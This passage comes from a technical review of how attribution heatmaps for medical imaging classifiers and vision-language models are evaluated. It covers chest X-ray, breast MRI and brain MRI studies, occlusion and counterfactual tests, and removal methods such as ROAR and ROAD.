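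The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Low resolution may be part of the reason. Grad-CAM produced a 14-by-14 grid, which the software stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell therefore covered a square roughly 140 pixels on a side, which is large enough to contain a small nodule.

Grad-CAM did beat the human benchmark on two findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was 128.1 per cent higher than the radiologists'. This gap reflects the outlines more than Grad-CAM's performance, because two groups of radiologists can agree that a lung shows consolidation and still draw very different borders. Even for an enlarged heart, where their outlines agreed best, the human IoU was only 0.720. The pointing game depends less on exact borders, and on that measure Grad-CAM did not significantly beat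 the radiologists on any finding.

Heatmaps from more recent models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline 57.5 per cent of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1 per cent for the transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for the radiologists.

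These averages hide large differences between findings. The DenseNet's heatmaps hit 96.4 per cent of the enlarged hearts in the NIH test images but only 5.3 per cent of the pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) in X-rays from Hanoi. The rate for enlarged hearts is less impressive than it looks, because a heart is large and sits in nearly the same place on every X-ray.

Tests of overlap remain common. *XBench* (2025), for example, scores seven models that match X-rays with text, using 12,601 cases and 36 findings. It measures localization with the pointing game, IoU and a close relative of IoU.

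### A fault in the model or in the heatmap?

Poor overlap has several possible causes. The CheXlocalize team illustrates this with two imaginary models that are equally accurate, one relying on the disease and the other on something else in the picture, and with two heatmap methods, one faithful and one not. Three of the four combinations can produce poor overlap:

- The heatmap is faithful, but the model relies on the wrong thing. The heatmap is doing its job, and the developer should fix the model.
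- The model relies on the disease, but the heatmap is unfaithful. The developer may throw away a model that works, which the team calls its "nightmare scenario".
- The model relies on the wrong thing and the heatmap is unfaithful too.

The score is the same in each case, so it can't tell the developer what to do.

A model trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect chest drains instead. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the tube is visible in many of the X-rays that carry the label. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts in medical imaging, meaning features that accompany a diagnosis in the training data but are not signs of the disease. A model that relies on the drain is of little use to patients who have not yet been treated, because they have no drain. If a model does rely on it, a faithful heatmap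 should highlight the drain, and would score close to zero against an outline of the collapsed lung.

For one common design of network, algebra removes part of the doubt about the heatmap. DenseNet-121 ends by averaging each of its last grids $A_k$ over all $H \times W$ cells and adding up the averages with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$. The score for a finding is

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

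If $M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$ is the total contribution of the cell at position $(u,v)$, changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

For this design, Grad-CAM is the same map $M$, up to a constant factor, with its negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map before that step is an exact rearrangement of the score. It therefore correctly shows how much each cell of the final layer contributed. But it doesn't correctly show which pixels mattered, because each cell combines information from a wide area of the X-ray through the earlier layers. For example, a drain near the edge of the lung can influence a cell some distance away.

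To identify which part of the pipeline is at fault, researchers need evidence about the model that doesn't come from a heatmap. They can create it by adding a known feature to the images, as Zhou and colleagues did with bird photographs. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) added three kinds of artificial confounder to chest X-rays and tested whether six explanation techniques would reveal them. SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, did best. These results help in choosing a method, but they don't show which features of a particular patient's X-ray an ordinary model relied on.

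Researchers can also cover part of the picture and run the model again. *Mask of Truth* does this with chest X-rays and photographs of the retina to check whether classifiers rely on regions that should be irrelevant. The 2026 tests combine this kind of check with a comparison of heatmaps.

### Editing the finding out of the picture

Xiong, Jin and colleagues study models that take an image and a written question and reply in text in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026). Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, keeps only cases with evidence that the model's answer depended on the region experts had marked. If a heatmap misses that region, the heatmap is therefore more likely to be at fault.

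The evidence comes from counterfactual images, which show how the same X-ray might look if one thing about it were different. An image generator repaints a lesion as healthy tissue instead of covering it with a black square, which never occurs in a normal X-ray. Xiong and colleagues use an editor called RadEdit, which takes a region and a short text instruction.

They start from three public datasets in which experts have drawn boxes around findings, and turn each finding into a yes-or-no question about whether it is present. Suppose an X-ray shows fluid at the base of the left lung, with a box around it. The case has to pass three filters:

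1. The model answers the question correctly. The questions all come from findings that experts marked, so the correct answer is yes.
2. RadEdit repaints the inside of the box with the instruction that there is no fluid, and the model's answer changes to no.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, once with the instruction that there is no fluid and once with the instruction that there is no abnormality. The answer remains yes both times.

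The second filter removes the marked evidence, and the third keeps it but changes the rest of the image, so they resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures for text. A model that gives a positive prediction for every image would pass the first filter but fail the second. The third filter catches models whose predictions change after any edit to the image.

Six models each answered 6,170 questions with a plain yes or no, giving about 37,000 answers. Roughly half were correct, and only about a tenth of the correct ones (1,880) passed all three filters. Xiong and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, and 2,060 of those answers passed.

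Models may also have used the finding for some of the other nine tenths of the correct answers. Some models clearly used something outside the box or guessed yes. But RadEdit may also have left traces of the finding in the image, which would justify an unchanged answer. A model may also have had two pieces of evidence, such as a collapsed lung and a drain, either of which was enough on its own, as with the fire alarm's two sensors.

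Xiong and colleagues ran 11 attribution methods on the surviving cases, turned the heatmaps into boxes and compared these with the experts' boxes. The table gives the results on plain answers for four of these methods and for MedFocus, which Xiong and colleagues developed. Precision is the share of the heatmap's area that lies inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of the expert's region that the heatmap covers. The three datasets are ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, and all figures are percentages.

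| Method | ImaGenome: IoU | Precision | Recall | VinDr-CXR: IoU | PadChest-GR: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention takes the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the picture feeds into the answer, and multiplies them by gradients. On ImaGenome it has the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods, but its recall is 99.9 per cent, and on the other two datasets recall is exactly 100. If a heatmap $H$ covers the whole of the expert's region $E$, then

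$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|} = \frac{|E|}{|H|} = \text{precision}$$

The method's precision is 39 per cent on ImaGenome, where the experts' regions are large, and 8 per cent on VinDr-CXR, where they are small. This is the pattern to expect from a method that highlights nearly the entire X-ray every time. If it reached full recall by drawing only slightly generous boxes, its precision would be high. It came first among the existing methods because large boxes score well on IoU when the target is large.

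Xiong and colleagues tried to give the other methods a fairer chance, but the same problem affects the results. For three of the methods, they used a separate set of questions to tune the cut-off that turns a heatmap into boxes. The average IoU rose from 13.2 to 26.4 for integrated gradients, from 14.0 to 25.3 for a single attention head, and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. Gradient-weighted attention averages about 26 over the same 1,880 cases. After tuning, the three methods had roughly the IoU that a user could get by highlighting nearly everything, though their precision was somewhat better. The results would have shown this if they had included a row for a box around the entire image.

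When the models reasoned step by step, many of the methods did worse. For example, the IoU of Grad-CAM++ on ImaGenome fell from 30.5 to 23.7.

MedFocus takes a different approach. It first divides the X-ray into 11 named parts, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching it to a normal X-ray in which the parts are already known. It then blacks out the box around each part and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. For an answer made of words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score of part $c$ is

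$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid \text{X-ray}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{X-ray without } c)\big)$$

where each probability also takes the question and the preceding words as given. If the answer is a single "yes" whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. MedFocus also tries four pairs, such as both lungs together, and reports whichever part or pair has the highest score. If nothing reduces the probability by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image.

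MedFocus leads the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and 1.2 on VinDr-CXR. The ImaGenome lead is the least informative, because MedFocus chooses from 11 parts taken from ImaGenome's own list of anatomical regions. These include the regions the experts used, which the other methods have to find without a list. The list helps less on VinDr-CXR because a whole lung is a poor match for a small nodule, and occlusion had higher precision than MedFocus there (22 per cent against 16).

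The benchmark also favors MedFocus over gradient methods, which measure something else. It selects cases in which removing a region changes the answer, and MedFocus searches for the region whose removal changes the answer most. Still, there is good evidence that the region MedFocus chooses matters. Blacking it out reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere left that probability at 0.57.

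The filters also limit which cases the results cover. Cases with large regions are more likely to pass, because repainting more of the picture removes more evidence. On ImaGenome, findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8 per cent of the questions but 44.7 per cent of the cases that passed. A changed answer shows that something inside the box mattered, which is not very specific if the box contains both lungs. Two medical models, both versions of Google's MedGemma, account for 505 of the 804 ImaGenome cases with plain answers, so the averages reflect those two more than the other four models.

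Xiong and colleagues exclude wrong answers because they think nobody can say what a correct attribution for a wrong answer would be. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a radiologist most needs a warning when the model is wrong. They also accept that the filters may discard findings that depend on the whole image. For example, doctors recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, but a box around the heart leaves out the width of the chest. The method also needs an image editor that can convincingly repaint one region, and they know of none for CT or MRI scans.

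### Hiding one patch at a time

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) use a method that needs no image editor. They take MedGemma's attention weights on 637 X-rays from PadChest, the collection PadChest-GR is drawn from, and measure what share of the strongest attention falls inside the radiologist's box. They then repeat the measurement with three false boxes: the real box shifted sideways or up and down, a box placed at random far from the real one, and a box of random size.

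The real box contained 3.7 per cent of the attention, compared with 4.2 per cent for the shifted box, 4.8 for the random-size box and 5.2 for the distant box. This comparison shows that the attention was not concentrated on the finding. The low share alone would not show this, because it might only mean that the boxes are small.

This is still a test of overlap, so it can't say whether the model ignored the finding or the attention misrepresents the model. To separate the two, Sadanandan and Behzadan divide each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, cover one patch at a time with grey and run the model again, 256 times per picture. For each patch they record

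$$\delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patch hidden}}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers its answer. The result is a second map, showing how much the answer depends on each patch. If attention were a good guide to what the model used, patches with high attention would tend to have a high $\delta$, and the rank correlation between the two maps would be clearly positive.

They applied this to MedGemma and to two fine-tuned versions of it that had learned to give the same answer when someone rephrases the question. They also applied it to two other vision-language models, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL and the radiology model LLaVA-RAD.

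| Model | Correlation of attention with $\delta$ | Share of attention in the box | Share of occlusion effect in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, some layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

The last two columns help answer a question that CheXlocalize could not. For all three versions of MedGemma, the radiologist's box contains a larger share of the occlusion effect than of the attention. These models depended on the finding more than their heatmaps suggest, so the heatmaps are at least partly at fault. For Qwen3-VL, the box contains a fifth of the attention but only 3 per cent of the effect on the model's answers, so the heatmap overstates how much the model depended on the finding.

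LLaVA-RAD is the only model with a positive correlation between its attention and its occlusion map. The correlation is slight and means little, because the occlusion map is almost empty and the model gives the same answer 99.1 per cent of the time when it receives the question without the image.

Other methods have the same problem as raw attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared them with the absolute value of $\delta$. Integrated gradients had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 for the three versions of MedGemma, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image, had correlations of about 0.01.

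They conclude that these heatmaps are reassuring but not faithful. To show that the tests are not at fault, they use two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM as positive controls and report that both pass the same protocol. The detailed results support this claim less strongly than it suggests. On the CheXlocalize outlines, one of the two classifiers scored 37.5 per cent in the pointing game, while the best vision-language heatmaps reached 51 per cent. That classifier had 20.9 per cent of its heatmap inside the outlines, against 21.4 per cent for the best vision-language result. Its lead over a control with shuffled outlines was 12.5 points, compared with 17.1 points for a fine-tuned MedGemma with a gradient-based heatmap.

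The classifier beats chance, but so do some of the heatmaps that the controls are supposed to identify as failures. For the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan themselves report significant results on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. The claim that classifiers localize well and vision-language models do not is stronger than these results support.

More importantly, the paper reports no classifier results for the patch-by-patch occlusion test, which is the basis for its main causal claim. That test has no example of a heatmap that passes. The paper did include a classifier in an insertion test, where its heatmap scored 0.690 and a random order scored 0.666. The difference of 0.024 is statistically significant, but it equals the upper limit the paper gives for the differences in the vision-language models, which it describes as uniformly small.

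A positive control would matter here because occlusion can miss evidence spread over many patches, such as an enlarged heart. Even a perfect heatmap might then correlate poorly with the occlusion result. Sadanandan and Behzadan did try a different fill for the hidden patches, but it did not produce a positive correlation.

The correlation is also not consistently negative. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, it was between +0.05 and +0.06 for the three versions of MedGemma. Neither dataset shows a strong positive correlation, which is enough to make the attention maps a poor guide to the evidence behind an answer. However, the results do not show that these models attend to precisely the parts they do not use.

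Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, without heatmaps because it doesn't expose the attention weights that the other tests need. They covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect, by 0.568 on the scale of the answer margin. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, which is indistinguishable from zero. CheXagent seems to rely on the marked findings in one collection of X-rays but not in the other, so results from one hospital may not hold at another.

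### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong finding?

An imperfect heatmap could still be useful in hospitals if it looked different when the model was wrong. A radiologist or a program could then treat a strange heatmap as a warning. It would take trials with doctors to find out whether heatmaps improve their decisions, but Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do look different when the model is wrong.

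They ran their two NIH-trained networks on X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi that supplied VinDr-CXR. Each network made 303,768 predictions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive predictions were wrong, depending on the site and the network, so there were many errors to detect.

A wrongly reported finding has no correct outline to compare with. Chapagai and colleagues therefore measured whether the heatmap was concentrated on the chest instead of the shoulders, the neck or the border of the picture:

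$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the heatmap, $E$ is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap has an $E$ of 1. To see whether $E$ could detect errors, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct report had a higher $E$ than a randomly chosen wrong one. This frequency is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. For comparison, they did the same with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cut-off for reporting a finding.

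| DenseNet-121 | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap concentration ($E$) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

At the first two sites, the heatmap was no better than chance. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but less so than the network's own confidence. For the transformer, $E$ stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at all three sites. LIME and SHAP heatmaps, computed for a smaller set of X-rays, were not dependable signals either.

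When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, the Grad-CAM heatmaps changed almost completely, so the heatmaps do depend on the network and pass the sanity check of Adebayo and colleagues. Chapagai and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a network confidently reports a finding when it detects something that resembles the disease, and a false resemblance is usually in the chest too. A heatmap can therefore show what the network used reasonably accurately and still look equally sensible whether the network is right or wrong.

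Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether $E$ improves a detector that combines several signals. They fitted the detector at the NIH, first using the network's confidence and how closely its outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed, and then adding $E$. Adding $E$ did not raise the detection score by more than 0.005 at any site, and it lowered the score by 0.023 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. At the NIH, reports with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, other things being equal, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. But in Hanoi such reports were more likely to be right. Part of this reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases, because the heatmap carried little information for any single finding at either site.

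The measure is coarse and would miss a heatmap that highlights the wrong lung. Chapagai and colleagues note that other properties, such as disagreement between methods, might work better. For now, though, a hospital that wants to catch errors would do better to use the model's confidence. Keeping only the half of the DenseNet's reports with the highest confidence would have lowered the share of false reports in Hanoi from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would have lowered it only to 50.3 per cent.

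The DenseNet's worst failure at Stanford was missing almost all cases of fluid in the lungs, which its heatmaps for reported findings would not have shown. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, it detected 42.4 per cent of these cases at the NIH but 0.8 per cent at Stanford. It still ranked patients with the condition well above those without it, so the remedy was to choose a new cut-off using labelled X-rays from Stanford.

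## Breast and brain MRI: how a region is removed changes the result

Researchers testing chest X-ray models covered regions with grey, blacked them out or repainted them as healthy tissue. A model can respond differently to each method.

A scan is a grid of brightness values, and most networks need a number in every cell, so a tester who removes a region has to put something in its place. Any replacement can affect the result. On a contrast-enhanced MRI scan, where tumours often appear bright, a white patch can resemble disease and a black one can resemble air. A blurred patch keeps the rough shape of what was there. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists other medical studies that fill the gap with realistic healthy tissue.

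*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement strongly affects insertion and deletion scores and the ranking of attribution methods. It also describes a trade-off in which replacements that remove more information tend to produce less natural images.

### Four ways to remove a patch

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured this effect on breast MRI. The model classifies a scan of one breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It is a transformer that cuts each slice of the three-dimensional scan into patches and then combines the slices. The dataset has 1,022 scans, 116 of them held out for testing.

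They compared seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the model's attention weights. Rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how information travels through the network. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average gradient.

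For the deletion score, they removed patches in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time, and replaced them in four ways. On a scale where the average brightness is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, their black was −10 and their white was +10, both outside the range of the test scans. The third replacement was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the model's calculation. Lower scores are better:

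| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM seems barely better than chance and HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, both are clearly better than chance. Grad-CAM's score is almost the same in both columns, but the random ranking's score rises from 0.355 to 0.512. A tester who used black patches without a random control would see a low score for Grad-CAM and might take it as evidence of faithfulness.

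Every ranking in the black column scores only slightly above 0.333, which would be the average confidence over three classes if the model gave the same output for every scan. A few black patches were therefore probably enough to stop the rest of the scan from affecting the output.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Their figures support this more clearly for how far methods beat chance than for which methods rank highest. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout lead in all four columns, never more than 0.010 apart and with overlapping confidence intervals. A simple replacement can also work, since Grad-CAM's lead over the random ranking was 0.153 with the darkest value, compared with 0.176 with attention masking and 0.008 with black. Much of the problem with black therefore seems to come from its extreme value of −10.

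### Why unnatural inputs hide the difference

A network's output is hard to predict on an input very different from its training data (an out-of-distribution input). As Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, the model's confidence may therefore fall when pixels are removed, even if those pixels did not matter.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect with ImageNet photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small square patches at random and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the altered images. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what remained visible. The network's prediction also changed quickly when they blacked out the least important patches first.

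Blacking out patches makes it hard to tell a good attribution from a bad one. Jain and colleagues removed patches from images given to a ResNet-50, following four rankings: LIME applied to the network itself, LIME applied to a second copy trained from a different random start, LIME applied to a transformer, and a random ranking. The predictions changed at about the same rate under all four, because black patches disrupted the network wherever they fell.

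The problem also affects attribution methods that remove regions to compute their explanations, such as LIME. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours, the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random explanations would.

### How attention masking works

A transformer can avoid the replacement value because it processes an image as a set of patches. In each layer, patch $i$ collects information from every patch $j$ in proportion to an attention weight:

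$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the network's score for how much patch $j$ should contribute to patch $i$. Attention masking sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every removed patch $j$. That patch's weight becomes 0, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the tester removes the first, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. A patch that is blacked out instead stays in the calculation and can still influence the result.

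Jain and colleagues used a close equivalent, dropping the removed patches from the set. Their transformer kept its original prediction for most images even when large parts were missing. Its own LIME explanation did clearly better than the other three, so the test now showed a difference between them.

Convolutional networks, including the DenseNet models common in chest X-ray research, cannot use attention masking because their filters slide across an unbroken grid in which every cell needs a value. Even for a transformer, an incomplete scan differs from a complete one, so attention masking may reduce the out-of-distribution problem without eliminating it.

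### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

Grad-CAM is class-specific, meaning it produces a separate heatmap for each possible answer, such as "malignant" or "benign". Attention rollout is class-agnostic. It produces the same heatmap for every answer because attention weights are not tied to a class.

The deletion test measures the model's confidence in one class as regions are removed, which favours class-specific maps. Suppose one patch of a scan raises the model's confidence in "malignant" and another lowers it. A class-specific map for "malignant" ranks the first patch high and the second low. A class-agnostic map may rank both high, since both affect the model's output. Removing the second patch raises the confidence in "malignant", which worsens the class-agnostic map's score even though the map correctly ranked the patch as important.

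Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using the size of each gradient and ignoring its sign. These are the deletion scores with attention masking:

| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
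| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

When both methods are class-agnostic, last-layer attention scores better on faithfulness than Grad-CAM, which is only slightly ahead of the random ranking. Grad-CAM's usual score is much better than last-layer attention's, but part of that advantage comes from information about the class. The rest of the drop in Grad-CAM's score may come from the averaging used to make it class-agnostic, which its designers did not intend. Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that their way of converting it is the best one.

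The right kind of map depends on what the user wants to know. A radiologist who asks why the model predicted "malignant" rather than "benign" needs a class-specific map. A developer who wants to find every part of the scan that affects the model could use a class-agnostic one.

### A model that is right 57 per cent of the time

The breast MRI model had an accuracy of 0.57. It did best at separating malignant scans from the others, but still missed 47 per cent of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues argue that the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the tests, because a faithful explanation also describes the model's mistakes. That is correct, but the same methods might not do best on a more accurate model, which may rely on different evidence. A model whose confidence is low to begin with also has less of it to lose when a region is removed, which leaves less room for the methods to differ.

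Because accuracy is low, it also matters which class the test tracks. The model predicts the wrong class in 43 per cent of scans, so a test that tracked the true class would often measure the model's confidence in a class it had not predicted.

Other medical studies do not settle which method is best. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on blood cell images and breast ultrasound. They conclude that Grad-CAM was better for all four transformers they tested, but this is inconsistent with their own deletion scores, where lower is better. On blood cells, Grad-CAM scored better than rollout with DINO (0.27 against 0.36) but worse with Swin (0.82 against 0.60). The breast MRI model is built on a later version of DINO, which may be one reason Grad-CAM did well there. Chung,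 Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, found that plain attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM on four other medical datasets, and that methods designed for transformers did better still.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed an earlier remedy for unnatural inputs, which is to train a new network on them. In this method, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), the tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution score, replaces the top fraction with the average colour, and trains the new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate on the altered test images, the attribution had found pixels that carried useful information.

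They showed the need for retraining by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the images still contained most of the useful information, which the original network could not use.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, all popular methods, did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did much better than random. These were VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before combining them.

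ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions. With the fire alarm that sounds for either smoke or heat, a network retrained without the smoke reading can learn to use heat if the two always occur together. Its accuracy will then not fall, even if the original network relied entirely on smoke. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

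### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Retraining creates another problem, because the retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good attribution marks as important removes the object but leaves a hole in its place. A retrained network can stay accurate by using the position of the hole, so the good attribution gets a poor score.

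The shapes of removed regions can themselves carry information about an image's class. A network trained only on the outlines of removed pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. Similarly, *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025) reports that classifiers of brain scans used the contour left by software that removes the skull from the picture.

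Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the hole hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

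Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the most relevant pixels first and by removing the least relevant first. When they replaced removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. They therefore skip retraining, cutting the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

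A correlation of 0.61 still leaves considerable disagreement, and is below the 0.8 that Duan and colleagues required for a strong correlation in Meta-Rank. Averaging neighbours is also a crude approximation for large regions. If a tester removes a whole tumour, the filling spreads inwards from the tumour's edge and produces a smooth area that may not resemble healthy tissue.

Both remedies also tend to give blurred heatmaps better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the heatmaps of several methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

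The likely reason is that one large hole removes more information than many scattered ones. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from bird photographs and retrained the network, its accuracy was 71 per cent. When they removed half of each photograph as a single random rectangle, accuracy was 28 per cent. Neither removal used any information about the model.

They expect similar problems in other removal tests, which would affect the breast MRI results. Grad-CAM usually highlights connected regions, whereas a random ranking scatters its patches, so part of Grad-CAM's lead of 0.176 may come from shape alone. A fairer control would be a heatmap of similar shape with no information about the scan, such as one from another patient. Testers can also repeat the evaluation with a second replacement for the removed regions, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026)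 does when comparing attribution methods.

### When the heatmap moves closer to the tumour

Some developers try to improve heatmaps during training instead of choosing a better attribution method afterwards. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied one such technique on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. The model, a ResNet-50, classifies each tumour as a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour.

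The technique, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, rewards the network for heatmaps that change in step with the image. If someone flips the scan, the heatmap should flip too. For scan $x_i$, with $g$ for the Grad-CAM heatmap and $T_i$ for a random flip or crop, the training penalty is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

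Here sim measures the similarity of two heatmaps and $\tau$ is a constant. The penalty is small when the flipped heatmap matches the heatmap of the flipped scan better than it matches the heatmaps of other scans. The radiologists' tumour outlines are used only to score the result, not for training.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
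| Share of heatmap inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Iterative removal of regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved closer to the tumours, but the three tests of faithfulness do not show a consistent change. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and the third measure, which removes whole regions in order of importance, stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are also no larger than the standard deviations across the five groups of patients used for testing (0.06 to 0.07), so they are weak evidence of a change in either direction.

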